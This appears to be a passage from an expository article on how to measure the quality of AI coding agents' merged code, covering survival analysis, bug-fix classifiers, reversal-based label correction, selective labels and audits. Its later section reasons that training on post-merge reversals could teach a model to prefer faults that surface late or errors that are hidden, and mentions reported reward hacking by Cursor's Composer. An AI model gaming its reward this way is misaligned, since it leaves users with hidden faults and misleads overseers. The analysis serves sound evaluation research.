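The choice of files has the largest effect on the results for supervised agents because one human pull request contained a huge bundled file. When the project regenerated that file, every line counted as modified. Including such files made human code look far less durable than agents' code.

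The researchers then ran 88 analyses, 44 for supervised agents and 44 for Devin, that combined the options for tracking, files, unit, definition and comparison. Half of each set compared code across all repositories and half within them. They calculated the uncertainty in several ways, including these two:

| Code | Comparison | Lines treated as independent: longer / no difference / sooner | Clustered by repository: longer / no difference / sooner |
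|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | Across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised agents | Within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin | Across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin | Within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

"Longer" means that the agents' code lasted significantly longer than human code, and "sooner" that developers modified it significantly sooner.

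For supervised agents, the direction of the result is solid, with 42 of the 44 hazard ratios below 1, which indicates longer survival. The researchers tested whether chance could explain this by shuffling the author labels among pull requests 500 times and repeating the analyses. The shuffled data rarely showed longer survival in as many analyses as the real data did (p = 0.008).

However, this result applies mainly to Copilot. Its hazard ratio within repositories was 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95), and it was the only one of the four agents whose interval excluded 1. Cursor's ratio was 1.81 in *Will It Survive?*, which counted each pull request once, and 0.38 in the re-analysis, which counted each line once. Neither was significant, because Cursor had only 44 pull requests.

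Whether developers appear to modify Devin's code sooner than human code from other projects depends on how the analysis handles related lines. Many of the lines share a repository, and often a single commit changed them. Treating every line as independent would usually lead a researcher to conclude that Devin's code is modified sooner. Clustering by repository makes the standard error of Devin's main estimate almost 50 times as large, and only three of the 15 "sooner" results remain. The shuffled data often produced at least three (p = 0.35).

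A single pull request to the PDF tool pdfme also strongly affects Devin's result. It supplied 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's code in the data, and developers had modified only 4.8% of them. Removing it raises Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Requiring eight months of follow-up has a similar effect, mainly because it excludes this pull request and other recent ones.

The 22 results of "no difference" within repositories don't show that Devin's code lasts as long as people's. Only 31 repositories contained both kinds of code, so the researchers could reliably detect a hazard ratio only if it was below 0.32 or above 3.13. Developers could be modifying Devin's code at twice the rate of human code without the analysis detecting it.

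The share of lines that developers modified varies widely between projects. In the weave project, they modified 17.2% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93.2% of those written by people. In mini-qr, they modified 73.3% of the agents' lines and 1.3% of people's. A team therefore can't infer how long its own agents' code will last from an average over such projects. All of the code in this data also dates from before August 2025.

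### Bug fixes and the choice of classifier

The higher rate of corrective maintenance, the most worrying result for agents, depends on how researchers identify bug fixes. There are too many commits to read by hand, so most studies search the commit messages for words such as "fix". The commit that only reformatted Devin's 128 lines is classified as a bug fix under keyword rules because its message began with "fix:".

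Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested keyword rules and three language models against a person's labels for 618 commits. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38, and the language models and their combined votes scored between 0.69 and 0.72. Agreement between two people who labeled the same commits was 0.68, so the models matched the person's labels about as closely as a second person would.

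The researchers then applied a design like Xia and Miller's to their own data. With labels based mainly on keywords, the hazard of a corrective change was 32% lower for agents' lines than for people's, but with labels from a language model, it was 37% higher. Neither difference was significant.

That doesn't refute Xia and Miller. Their rules agreed with a human labeler at 0.94 on 100 commits, they passed ambiguous commits to a language model, and their data runs five months longer. But high overall agreement can hide errors that affect agents' and people's code differently. Rahman and Shihab found such an error in *Will It Survive?* when they searched for fragments of words. The security keyword "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commit messages, so preventive work seemed to make up 29.7% of the commits that modified agents' code and 18.8% of those that modified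 people's. When they searched for whole words, the shares were 3.9% and 3.5%.

After correcting the language models' labels for their known error rates, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab estimated that about 24% of modifying commits were bug fixes, whether the code was written by supervised agents, Devin or people. This is a share of commits, whereas Xia and Miller's ratio is a rate per line, so both could be right if fixes to agents' code change more lines at once. The evidence that agents' code needs more bug fixes is suggestive and rests on intervals that barely exclude 1.

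People made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code, but in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, agents opened most of the verified fixes to their own merged pull requests. Fixes are a minority of later changes, so agents could make most of the fixes while people make most of the changes overall.

### Good code that changes and bad code that stays

Survival, like acceptance, takes almost no effort to collect as a quality label, and Cursor's Keep Rate is a version of it. But people have many reasons to change good code. By a majority vote of the three language models, about half of the commits that modified agents' or people's lines added features or adapted the code to new requirements, roughly twice the share that fixed bugs. For example, when a volunteer rewrites the library's fee display to show euros, a correct line disappears because people use the program and want more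 from it.

Such changes make survival nearly useless for judging one pull request. Suppose that within six months developers modify 30% of correct changes and 40% of flawed ones. In the first section's example, 82% of accepted changes were correct, so the odds that a change was correct were 4.5 to 1. Surviving six months multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.6, to 5.25 to 1, which raises the chance that the change is correct to only 84%. The percentages are invented, but survival is weak evidence of correctness unless people modify flawed code far more often than correct code.

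Bad code can stay for a long time if nobody runs it or if its faults are easy to tolerate. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis before and after about 302,600 commits by five AI tools to find the problems each commit introduced. They then looked for the same problems in the latest version of each project. Of 464,900 problems, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there.

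Age made little difference to the share of problems that remained, which was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. It seems that developers remove most problems early or not at all, since steady removal would have left far fewer of the old ones. However, the older and newer problems also come from different commits and projects.

Of all the problems that the AI tools introduced, 89.3% were code smells such as unused variables, 6.0% affected correctness and 4.7% affected security, so the 22.7% is not a rate of undetected bugs. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the reported problems were real, and in about 85% of cases their method had correctly determined whether a problem was still present. The other 77.3% were not all repaired, because a problem also disappears when somebody deletes the file. The study didn't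 compare the AI code with human code or measure how often the affected code ran.

Its individual cases still show how long a clear fault can last. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, which crashes the program whenever that line runs. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In another project, in December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit, so the program can hang forever if the server doesn't answer. That line was still in the latest version Liu and colleagues examined, so it would rank among the most durable code on a survival curve.

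## Correcting acceptance labels with later reversals

A verified reversal points to a particular fault, unlike the loss of a merged line. Researchers can therefore label every merge "good" and change the label to "bad" if a reversal follows, but this corrects the label only when somebody finds, fixes and records the flaw. Reversals can reveal more about a whole group of merges, provided researchers also know how many flaws are never reversed.

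### Relabeling 1,000 merges

Let d be the share of merged changes that are flawed, which is 1 minus the label precision. Let s be the chance that developers reverse a flawed merge within the observation window. Let f be the chance that a sound merge has a recorded reversal.

Several steps determine s. If people notice half of the flaws in time and repair four-fifths of those, and a researcher links three-quarters of the repairs to the right merge, then s = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 30%. The other number, f, covers sound changes that a project withdrew for reasons such as release timing, as well as fixes that a researcher linked to the wrong merge. The reversal rate is

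r = ds + (1 − d)f.

Take 1,000 merges with d = 10%, s = 30% and f = 2%:

| | Reversed | Not reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Sound | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

All 1,000 merges start with the label "good", and 100 of those labels are wrong. Relabeling the 48 reversed merges corrects 30 labels but makes 18 others wrong, so 88 errors remain. Among the merges still labeled "good", 7.4% are flawed, down from 10%.

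Relabeling helps only if developers reverse more flawed changes than sound ones, which means ds must be larger than (1 − d)f. If only 5% of the merges were flawed, developers would reverse 15 flawed changes and 19 sound ones, and relabeling would raise the number of wrong labels from 50 to 54.

Checking each reversal, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did with candidate fixes, reduces f. But even a perfect check would leave 70 wrong labels, because it would miss flawed changes that nobody reversed.

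### From the reversal rate to the share of flawed merges

Solving the equation for d gives

d = (r − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (4.8 − 2) / (30 − 2) = 10%, which is the correct rate. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here, a reversal corresponds to a positive test result.

The correction works well when the test is accurate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. In a set of 200 skills with known answers, the scanner caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones. Overall, the scanner flagged 26.1% of skills, and the correction raised the estimated share of vulnerable skills to 26.5%.

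Reversals are a much poorer test than the scanner, because s − f is only 28 percentage points in the merge example, compared with about 77 for the scanner. The formula divides by this difference, so a small error in r becomes a large error in d. With 1,000 merges, chance variation in the number of reversals gives d a 95% range of about 5% to 15%, even if s and f are known exactly.

Usually nobody knows s, which is a bigger problem. The same reversal rate of 4.8%, with f at 2%, fits very different amounts of flawed code:

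| Chance that developers reverse a flawed merge (s) | Share of merges that are flawed (d) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 60% | 4.8% |

Verified fixes give a lower limit on the share of merges that were flawed. After allowing for errors in their verification, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues estimate a 30-day fix rate of 4.1% for agents' merges. Because this rate excludes false matches, it equals ds. Since s can't exceed 100%, at least about 4% of those merges were flawed. The share would be about 14% if s were 30%, and 41% if s were 10%.

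A reversal rate near zero is particularly easy to misread. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the problem patterns in the work of transaction agents and reported no problems at all in one batch. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such an insensitive check is uninformative about the true rate. That is slightly too strong if s, the share of flawed merges that are later reversed, is known. If s is 20% and no sound merges are reversed (f = 0), 100 merges without a reversal rule out a flawed share much above 15%, though the share could still be well above zero.

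The formula can also give a negative share when r is below f, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. For merges, this could happen by chance or because the researcher took f from a project that reverts sound code more often.

Differences in s cause the most trouble in comparisons. Suppose 10% of the merges by each of two agents are flawed. One agent works on a tool that few people use, where s is 30%, and the other on a busy payment page, where s is 60%. Their reversal rates are 4.8% and 7.8%, so the agent whose code gets closer scrutiny appears to write worse code. A difference in s could also explain the gap in verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found between agents and people. Equally good code would produce that gap if people were about 1.6 times as likely to find, repair and traceably record flaws in agents' code as flaws in people's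 code.

Within a single group, s also varies with the kind of fault. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) found that undiscovered vulnerabilities in Firefox code did not seem to be spread randomly across the files. The label errors fell mostly on code labeled clean, and according to the paper, a simple table of error rates probably could not correct them. An average s may therefore work for one batch of merges and fail for the next if the mix of faults has changed.

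*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a similar problem when it applied the correction to an AI system's judgments of whether two peer-review comments made the same point. It measured the system's accuracy on 164 pairs of comments and had to assume the same accuracy across 65,704 pairs. Its method for computing confidence intervals is still worth copying, because it accounts for uncertainty in the accuracy figures and resamples whole papers rather than single pairs, since pairs from one paper are related. A study of merges could resample whole repositories for the same reason.

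### Reversals that have not happened yet

A merge from yesterday has had almost no time to be reversed, so its s is near zero and rises as the merge ages. Studies have followed merged agent code for periods ranging from three days to about a year, according to a comparison by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab.

In research on predicting defective code changes, the delay before a change's label is known is called verification latency. Cabral, Minku and colleagues measured it in ten GitHub projects in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*. Defects took between 1 and 4,210 days to be found. The median ranged from 15 days in one project to 416.5 in another, and even in the quickest project a quarter of the defects took about 140 days or more. These figures cover only defects that were found, and they depend on SZZ, an algorithm that often traces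 a defect to the wrong commit.

Cabral and colleagues handle the delay with a waiting time. A change has no label until somebody finds a defect in it or the waiting time runs out, in which case it is labeled "clean". If somebody finds a defect later, the label switches to "defective" and the model trains on the example again. With a 90-day wait, the library's May change would count as clean from August and as defective from January.

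They chose 90 days as a compromise, because older changes may no longer resemble current ones. For coding agents, even a short waiting period can exclude much of the data. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had to drop 67 of 130 Claude Code merges because they had less than 30 days of data after the merge.

Delay also makes trends hard to interpret. In Camel, one of the ten projects, the share of changes with a known defect fell from around 40% to less than 10%. Cabral and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for such declines: the software became less defective as it matured (a fall in d), or people found defects faster in its early days (a fall in s).

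In *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Song and Minku studied prediction models on 13 projects and found that the choice of waiting time usually changed a model's estimated accuracy only slightly, though sometimes by a lot, and seldom changed which model ranked higher. When Song, Minku and Yao (2023) collected all the labels at one later date in *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures*, the error was always below 3%, even with a minimum wait of 15 days.

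Those results are reassuring for comparing two prediction models on the same changes. They don't apply to comparing two agents, because each agent's labels come from its own changes, which may get different amounts of scrutiny. Project histories also don't show label errors caused by defects that nobody found.

Online advertising has more elaborate methods for late labels. Advertisers want to predict whether a click will lead to a purchase or another "conversion", but conversions can take weeks. In a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 13% came more than two weeks after the click, as Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, report. Their method learns from the past how many conversions are still to come. For merges, with data up to 31 December, it would work like this:

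1. Pretend that today is 30 June, and discard every merge after that date.
2. Use the later data to see what happened to the remaining merges. Of 1,000 that were about a month old on 30 June, suppose that developers had already reversed 20, reversed another 30 by 31 December, and left 950 alone.
3. Calculate a weight for reversed merges. Only 20 of the 50 eventual reversals (40%) had happened by 30 June, so each one counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times.
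4. Calculate a weight for the rest. Of the 980 merges that looked clean on 30 June, 950 stayed that way, so each counts 950/980 ≈ 0.97 times.
5. Apply these weights to merges that are a month old on 31 December. If there are 1,000 of them with 20 reversals so far, they count as 50 reversals and 950 clean merges.

In practice, a model estimates the weights from each item's age and other features. Yasui and colleagues proved that a model trained on enough data with the right weights learns as if all the late labels had already arrived.

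The method assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) describes this assumption as common in the field. For code, weights from June would be wrong in December if agents had begun to make subtler mistakes, or if maintainers had new tools that found faults sooner.

*MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the delay into periods and trains a separate part of the model on each. For example, if developers reverse 2% of merges in the first week, 1.5% of the remainder in the next three weeks, and 3% of the rest in the following five months, the total reversed is 1 − 0.98 × 0.985 × 0.97, or about 6.4%. A ten-day-old merge can already be used to train the part for the first week, but it is too recent for the later periods. In the paper's tests on advertising data, this approach performed about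 as well as the method of Yasui and colleagues.

The closest parallel to a reversed merge is a refunded purchase. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, studied purchases on the shopping app Taobao. They compared a model that predicted lasting purchases directly with one that predicted purchases and refunds separately and then combined them:

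chance of a lasting purchase = chance of purchase × (1 − chance of refund).

The direct model predicted about 24% too many lasting purchases, and the combined model about 4% too many. Luo and colleagues explain that the direct model can't distinguish people who never bought from people who sent the item back. A model of code quality that gives rejected and reverted changes the same "bad" label would have the same problem.

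The comparison with advertising is limited because a reversal is only a sign of a flaw, whereas a purchase is what the advertiser wants to predict. A long enough wait therefore makes the advertiser's label correct. The weights in the numbered example recover the 5% of merges that developers will have reversed after another six months, but the share that is flawed could be much higher.

### Rejected changes have no later history

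Reversals also can't be used to identify correct changes that a reviewer rejected, no matter how long one waits, because only merged changes can be reverted.

In the first section's example, a maintainer merged 66 of 100 changes, 12 of them flawed. Suppose that later events revealed all 12. Label precision would then be known exactly, at 82%, but the share of correct submissions (q), the chance of accepting a correct one (a) and the false approval rate (b) would still depend on the 34 rejected changes:

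| The 34 rejected changes | q | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flawed | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| 6 correct, 28 flawed (as in the example) | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| All correct | 88% | 61% | 100% |

This is the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. Its records showed what happened when a loan officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, but not what would have happened when the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved. Similarly, if a new AI reviewer would approve 10 of the 34 changes that the maintainer rejected, the merge records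 leave its number of false approvals uncertain by up to 10.

Statisticians often correct for missing cases by giving more weight to observed cases that resemble them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that this can fail when people make the selection, because every kind of case needs a reasonable chance of being observed. If a project never merges changes that break the build, it has no merged examples to represent them. The decision-maker may also know things that are not in the data, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses. For example, a maintainer might remember that a contributor's last three fixes didn't work. The data may then give only a range of possible answers.

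Code has an advantage over bail and loans because the rejected change still exists. Researchers can run it, as *Merged, Not Measured* did with rejected speed-ups, or ask experts to judge it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes the second approach in medicine, for patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates predictions for these patients against experts' guesses and keeps them separate from patients with a known outcome. The same separation makes sense for code, because a rejected patch that crashes when run has a known fault, while a reviewer's opinion that it would have caused trouble later is a guess.

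Random assignment avoids part of the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes randomly choosing which cases come with an AI recommendation while a person still makes every decision. A project could similarly assign changes at random to two review methods. Suppose each method gets 100 changes. The first merges 66, of which 12 prove flawed, and the second merges 62, of which 6 prove flawed. The first has accepted 54 correct changes and the second 56. Because random assignment gives both groups about the same number of correct changes, the second method also rejected about two fewer of them. Chance could explain the difference in samples this small, but with enough changes, the project could learn which method is better without checking any rejected ones.

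### Auditing 200 merges that nobody reversed

Both that experiment and the Rogan-Gladen correction require finding flaws that didn't lead to a reversal. The most direct way to find them is to check a random sample of unreversed merges.

In the example with 1,000 merges, suppose that experts audit 200 of the 952 unreversed ones and find that 15 are flawed. That is 7.5%, which implies about 71 flawed merges among the 952. They also check the 48 reversals and confirm that 30 were deserved. The estimate for the whole group is

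30 + 952 × 15/200 ≈ 101 flawed merges,

with a 95% range of roughly 67 to 136. Since the sample covers more than a fifth of the unreversed merges, a standard adjustment for small populations narrows this to about 70 to 132.

The audit also provides the missing value of s. If 30 of about 101 flawed merges led to a reversal, s is about 30%, with a range of 22% to 45%. The project can use this estimate to correct reversal rates for the next few months, as long as the software's users, maintainers and faults stay similar.

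Most changes in a random sample are sound, so auditors find few defects for the time they put in. In *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Song, Minku and colleagues (2023) instead have practitioners inspect the changes that are more likely to contain defects. This finds more defects per hour, but the defect rate among these changes is too high to apply to the rest. Auditors can combine the two approaches by grouping merges by risk and sampling randomly within each group. Suppose they check 100 of the 200 riskiest merges and find 20 defective, then check 100 of the other 752 and find 4. The estimate is 20 × 2 + 4 × 7.52, or about 70 defective merges.

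Auditors make mistakes too, and their false alarms especially distort the estimate because most merges are sound. Suppose the auditors, who flagged 7.5% of their sample, catch 80% of flawed changes but also flag 5% of sound ones. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives a flaw rate of (7.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 3.3%. That is about 32 flawed merges among the 952, less than half the original estimate of 71. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) derives margins of error for estimates like this one, made by applying an imperfect test to a random sample from a fixed population.

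Preventing false alarms is better than correcting for them. An auditor who reports a flaw could supply an input that makes the program fail and name the requirement that the failure violates, and a second person could confirm both. Naming the requirement guards against the doubtful labels that Shen and colleagues found among their Django patches.

### Why a second reading is not enough

An audit that repeats the original review will miss most of the remaining flaws, because they are the ones such a review tends to miss. Suppose agents submit 100 flawed changes, 50 with obvious flaws and 50 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. They will reject 50 changes and merge the other 50, of which 5 have obvious flaws and 45 have subtle ones.

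If equally skilled reviewers reread the 50 flawed merges, they will catch 4 or 5 of the obvious faults and 4 or 5 of the subtle ones, about 9 in all. The first review caught half of the flawed changes, but the second catches only 18% of the rest. A project that relied on the second review to count its flawed merges would underestimate the number by a factor of more than five.

A stronger audit needs information that the first reviewer lacked. Auditors could write new tests without looking at the agent's tests, run the program on unusual inputs, ask somebody who knows the business rules, or study bug reports from after the merge. For the library, they might try loans that span New Year and show the results to a librarian. This takes time, and in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, two experienced researchers spent over 100 hours checking reported and undiscovered vulnerabilities by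 hand.

### Estimating false approval with planted faults and blind re-review

An audit of merges measures d, but b also depends on the flawed changes that reviewers rejected. One way to estimate b is to plant flawed changes in the normal review queue and count the approvals. If reviewers approve 30 of 100, b is about 30%, with a 95% range of 21% to 39%. Correct changes planted in the same way give an estimate of a. The project can then work out q from its ordinary acceptance rate with another version of the Rogan-Gladen formula:

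q = (acceptance rate − b) / (a − b).

If reviewers accept 66% of all changes, including 90% of good ones (a = 0.9) and 30% of bad ones (b = 0.3), then 60% of all changes are good (q) and 82% of accepted changes are good (label precision), as in the first section.

This works only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. If b is 0.45 for the flaws that agents normally produce, q is about 47% and precision about 64%. Faults that people discovered months after a merge are better to plant than invented ones, because they got past a real reviewer. But a set of only these faults would be too hard to spot and would make the estimate of b too high. The best mix would match the flaws in the agent's submissions, including those that reviewers usually catch.

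Maintainers should agree to the exercise beforehand, and the project needs a safeguard that keeps planted faults out of the software if reviewers approve them. Reviewers who know about the planted faults may be more careful than usual, so the estimate of b could be too low.

Blind re-review uses real changes instead. A strong audit first establishes which changes in a random sample are flawed. Other maintainers then judge the whole sample without seeing the original decisions or comments. The share of correct changes they approve estimates a, and the share of flawed changes they approve estimates b.

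The re-review sample has to include rejected changes. In the example with obvious and subtle faults, reviewers approve half of all flawed submissions, so b is 50%. But if the re-review covered only the 50 flawed changes that had been merged, reviewers would approve about 41 of them, and b would appear to be 82%.

Without the strong audit, a second round of review can show whether reviewers agree but not which decision was right, as with the human patches in the SWE-bench experiment.

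### Training on code that lasts

If approval is a risky reward, a company might reward a model only when its code is still in place some time after the merge. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) tested a related idea by training "critics", models that score an agent's work, to predict either whether a pull request would be merged or how much of the agent's code would remain in the final merged version. The critics scored 0.58 for merging and 0.69 for code survival, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

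Each critic was scored on predicting its own target, so the result shows that survival was easier to predict, not that it measures correctness better. The paper treats survival as a noisy learning signal. Survival here also covers only the period before the merge, so it excludes later reversals.

Reversals may arrive too late for fast training. Cursor keeps its training cycles to about five hours, partly so that the model learns from feedback on its own recent output. The company warns that training on another version's output would be harder and more likely to over-optimize the reward. A reversal after 90 days could arrive more than 400 such cycles after the model wrote the code.

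Incentives are also a concern, though this argument comes from the model, not from an experiment. Suppose a change earns a reward if reviewers merge it and nobody reverses it within the window. Half of the flawed changes have faults that surface quickly and a 55% chance of reversal within the window. The other half have faults that surface late and a 5% chance, so the average is still 30%.

| Change | Chance of a merge | Chance of a reversal after the merge | Chance of a reward |
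|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 2% | 88.2% |
| Flawed, surfaces quickly | 30% | 55% | 13.5% |
| Flawed, surfaces late | 30% | 5% | 28.5% |

Correct code gets by far the highest reward, so training should favor it wherever the model can produce it. When the model can't, code with a fault that surfaces late gets about twice the reward of code with a fault that surfaces quickly. With approval as the only reward, both would get 30%. Adding reversals therefore penalizes flawed code more on average, but also creates a preference for late faults.

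The model wouldn't need to plan any of this. It might learn that programs that hide an error and keep running last longer than programs that crash. The library's fault was of this kind, and it was harder to notice because borrowers seldom complain when they aren't charged a fee they owe.

Such training would also make the correction inaccurate. If 10% of merges were still flawed but all the faults surfaced late, the reversal rate would drop from 4.8% to 2.3%. A researcher who still assumed that s was 30% would estimate that only 1.1% of merges were flawed.

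The experiment by Wen and colleagues and the reward hacking by Cursor's Composer make the concern plausible, but neither involved training on reversals after a merge. A company that trains on them could regularly repeat the random audit and keep the results out of the reward. If the share of flawed merges in the audits stayed the same while reversals fell, the training would be making faults harder to notice.

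### Fair comparisons and gross failures

Reversals are more useful for comparing two groups of merges that get equal scrutiny. If s and f are the same for both, then

r₁ − r₂ = (d₁ − d₂)(s − f),

so the group with more reversals has more flawed code, even if nobody knows s. With s = 30% and f = 2%, a group with 10% flawed merges has a reversal rate of 4.8%, and one with 20% has a rate of 7.6%. The order is right, but the ratio of the rates is only about 1.6, although one group has twice as many flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 1,160 merges in each group, and more if merges from the same project tend to share the same fate.

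A company could scrutinize two agents' code almost equally by randomly assigning the agents similar tasks in the same codebase and hiding which agent wrote each change. It would also have to follow both agents' changes for the same length of time and search for repairs in the same way. It could then run a small audit of each agent's changes to check whether people were finding the same share of flaws in both.

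Reversals also work well for failures that nobody can overlook. Suppose 3% of merges would crash a widely used program at startup, and developers reverse 95% of those within a week. A week without a reversal is then good evidence that a merge doesn't have such a fault, because the chance that it does falls from 3% to about 0.2%. A sudden rise in early reversals is a good reason to stop merging an agent's work until somebody finds the cause.
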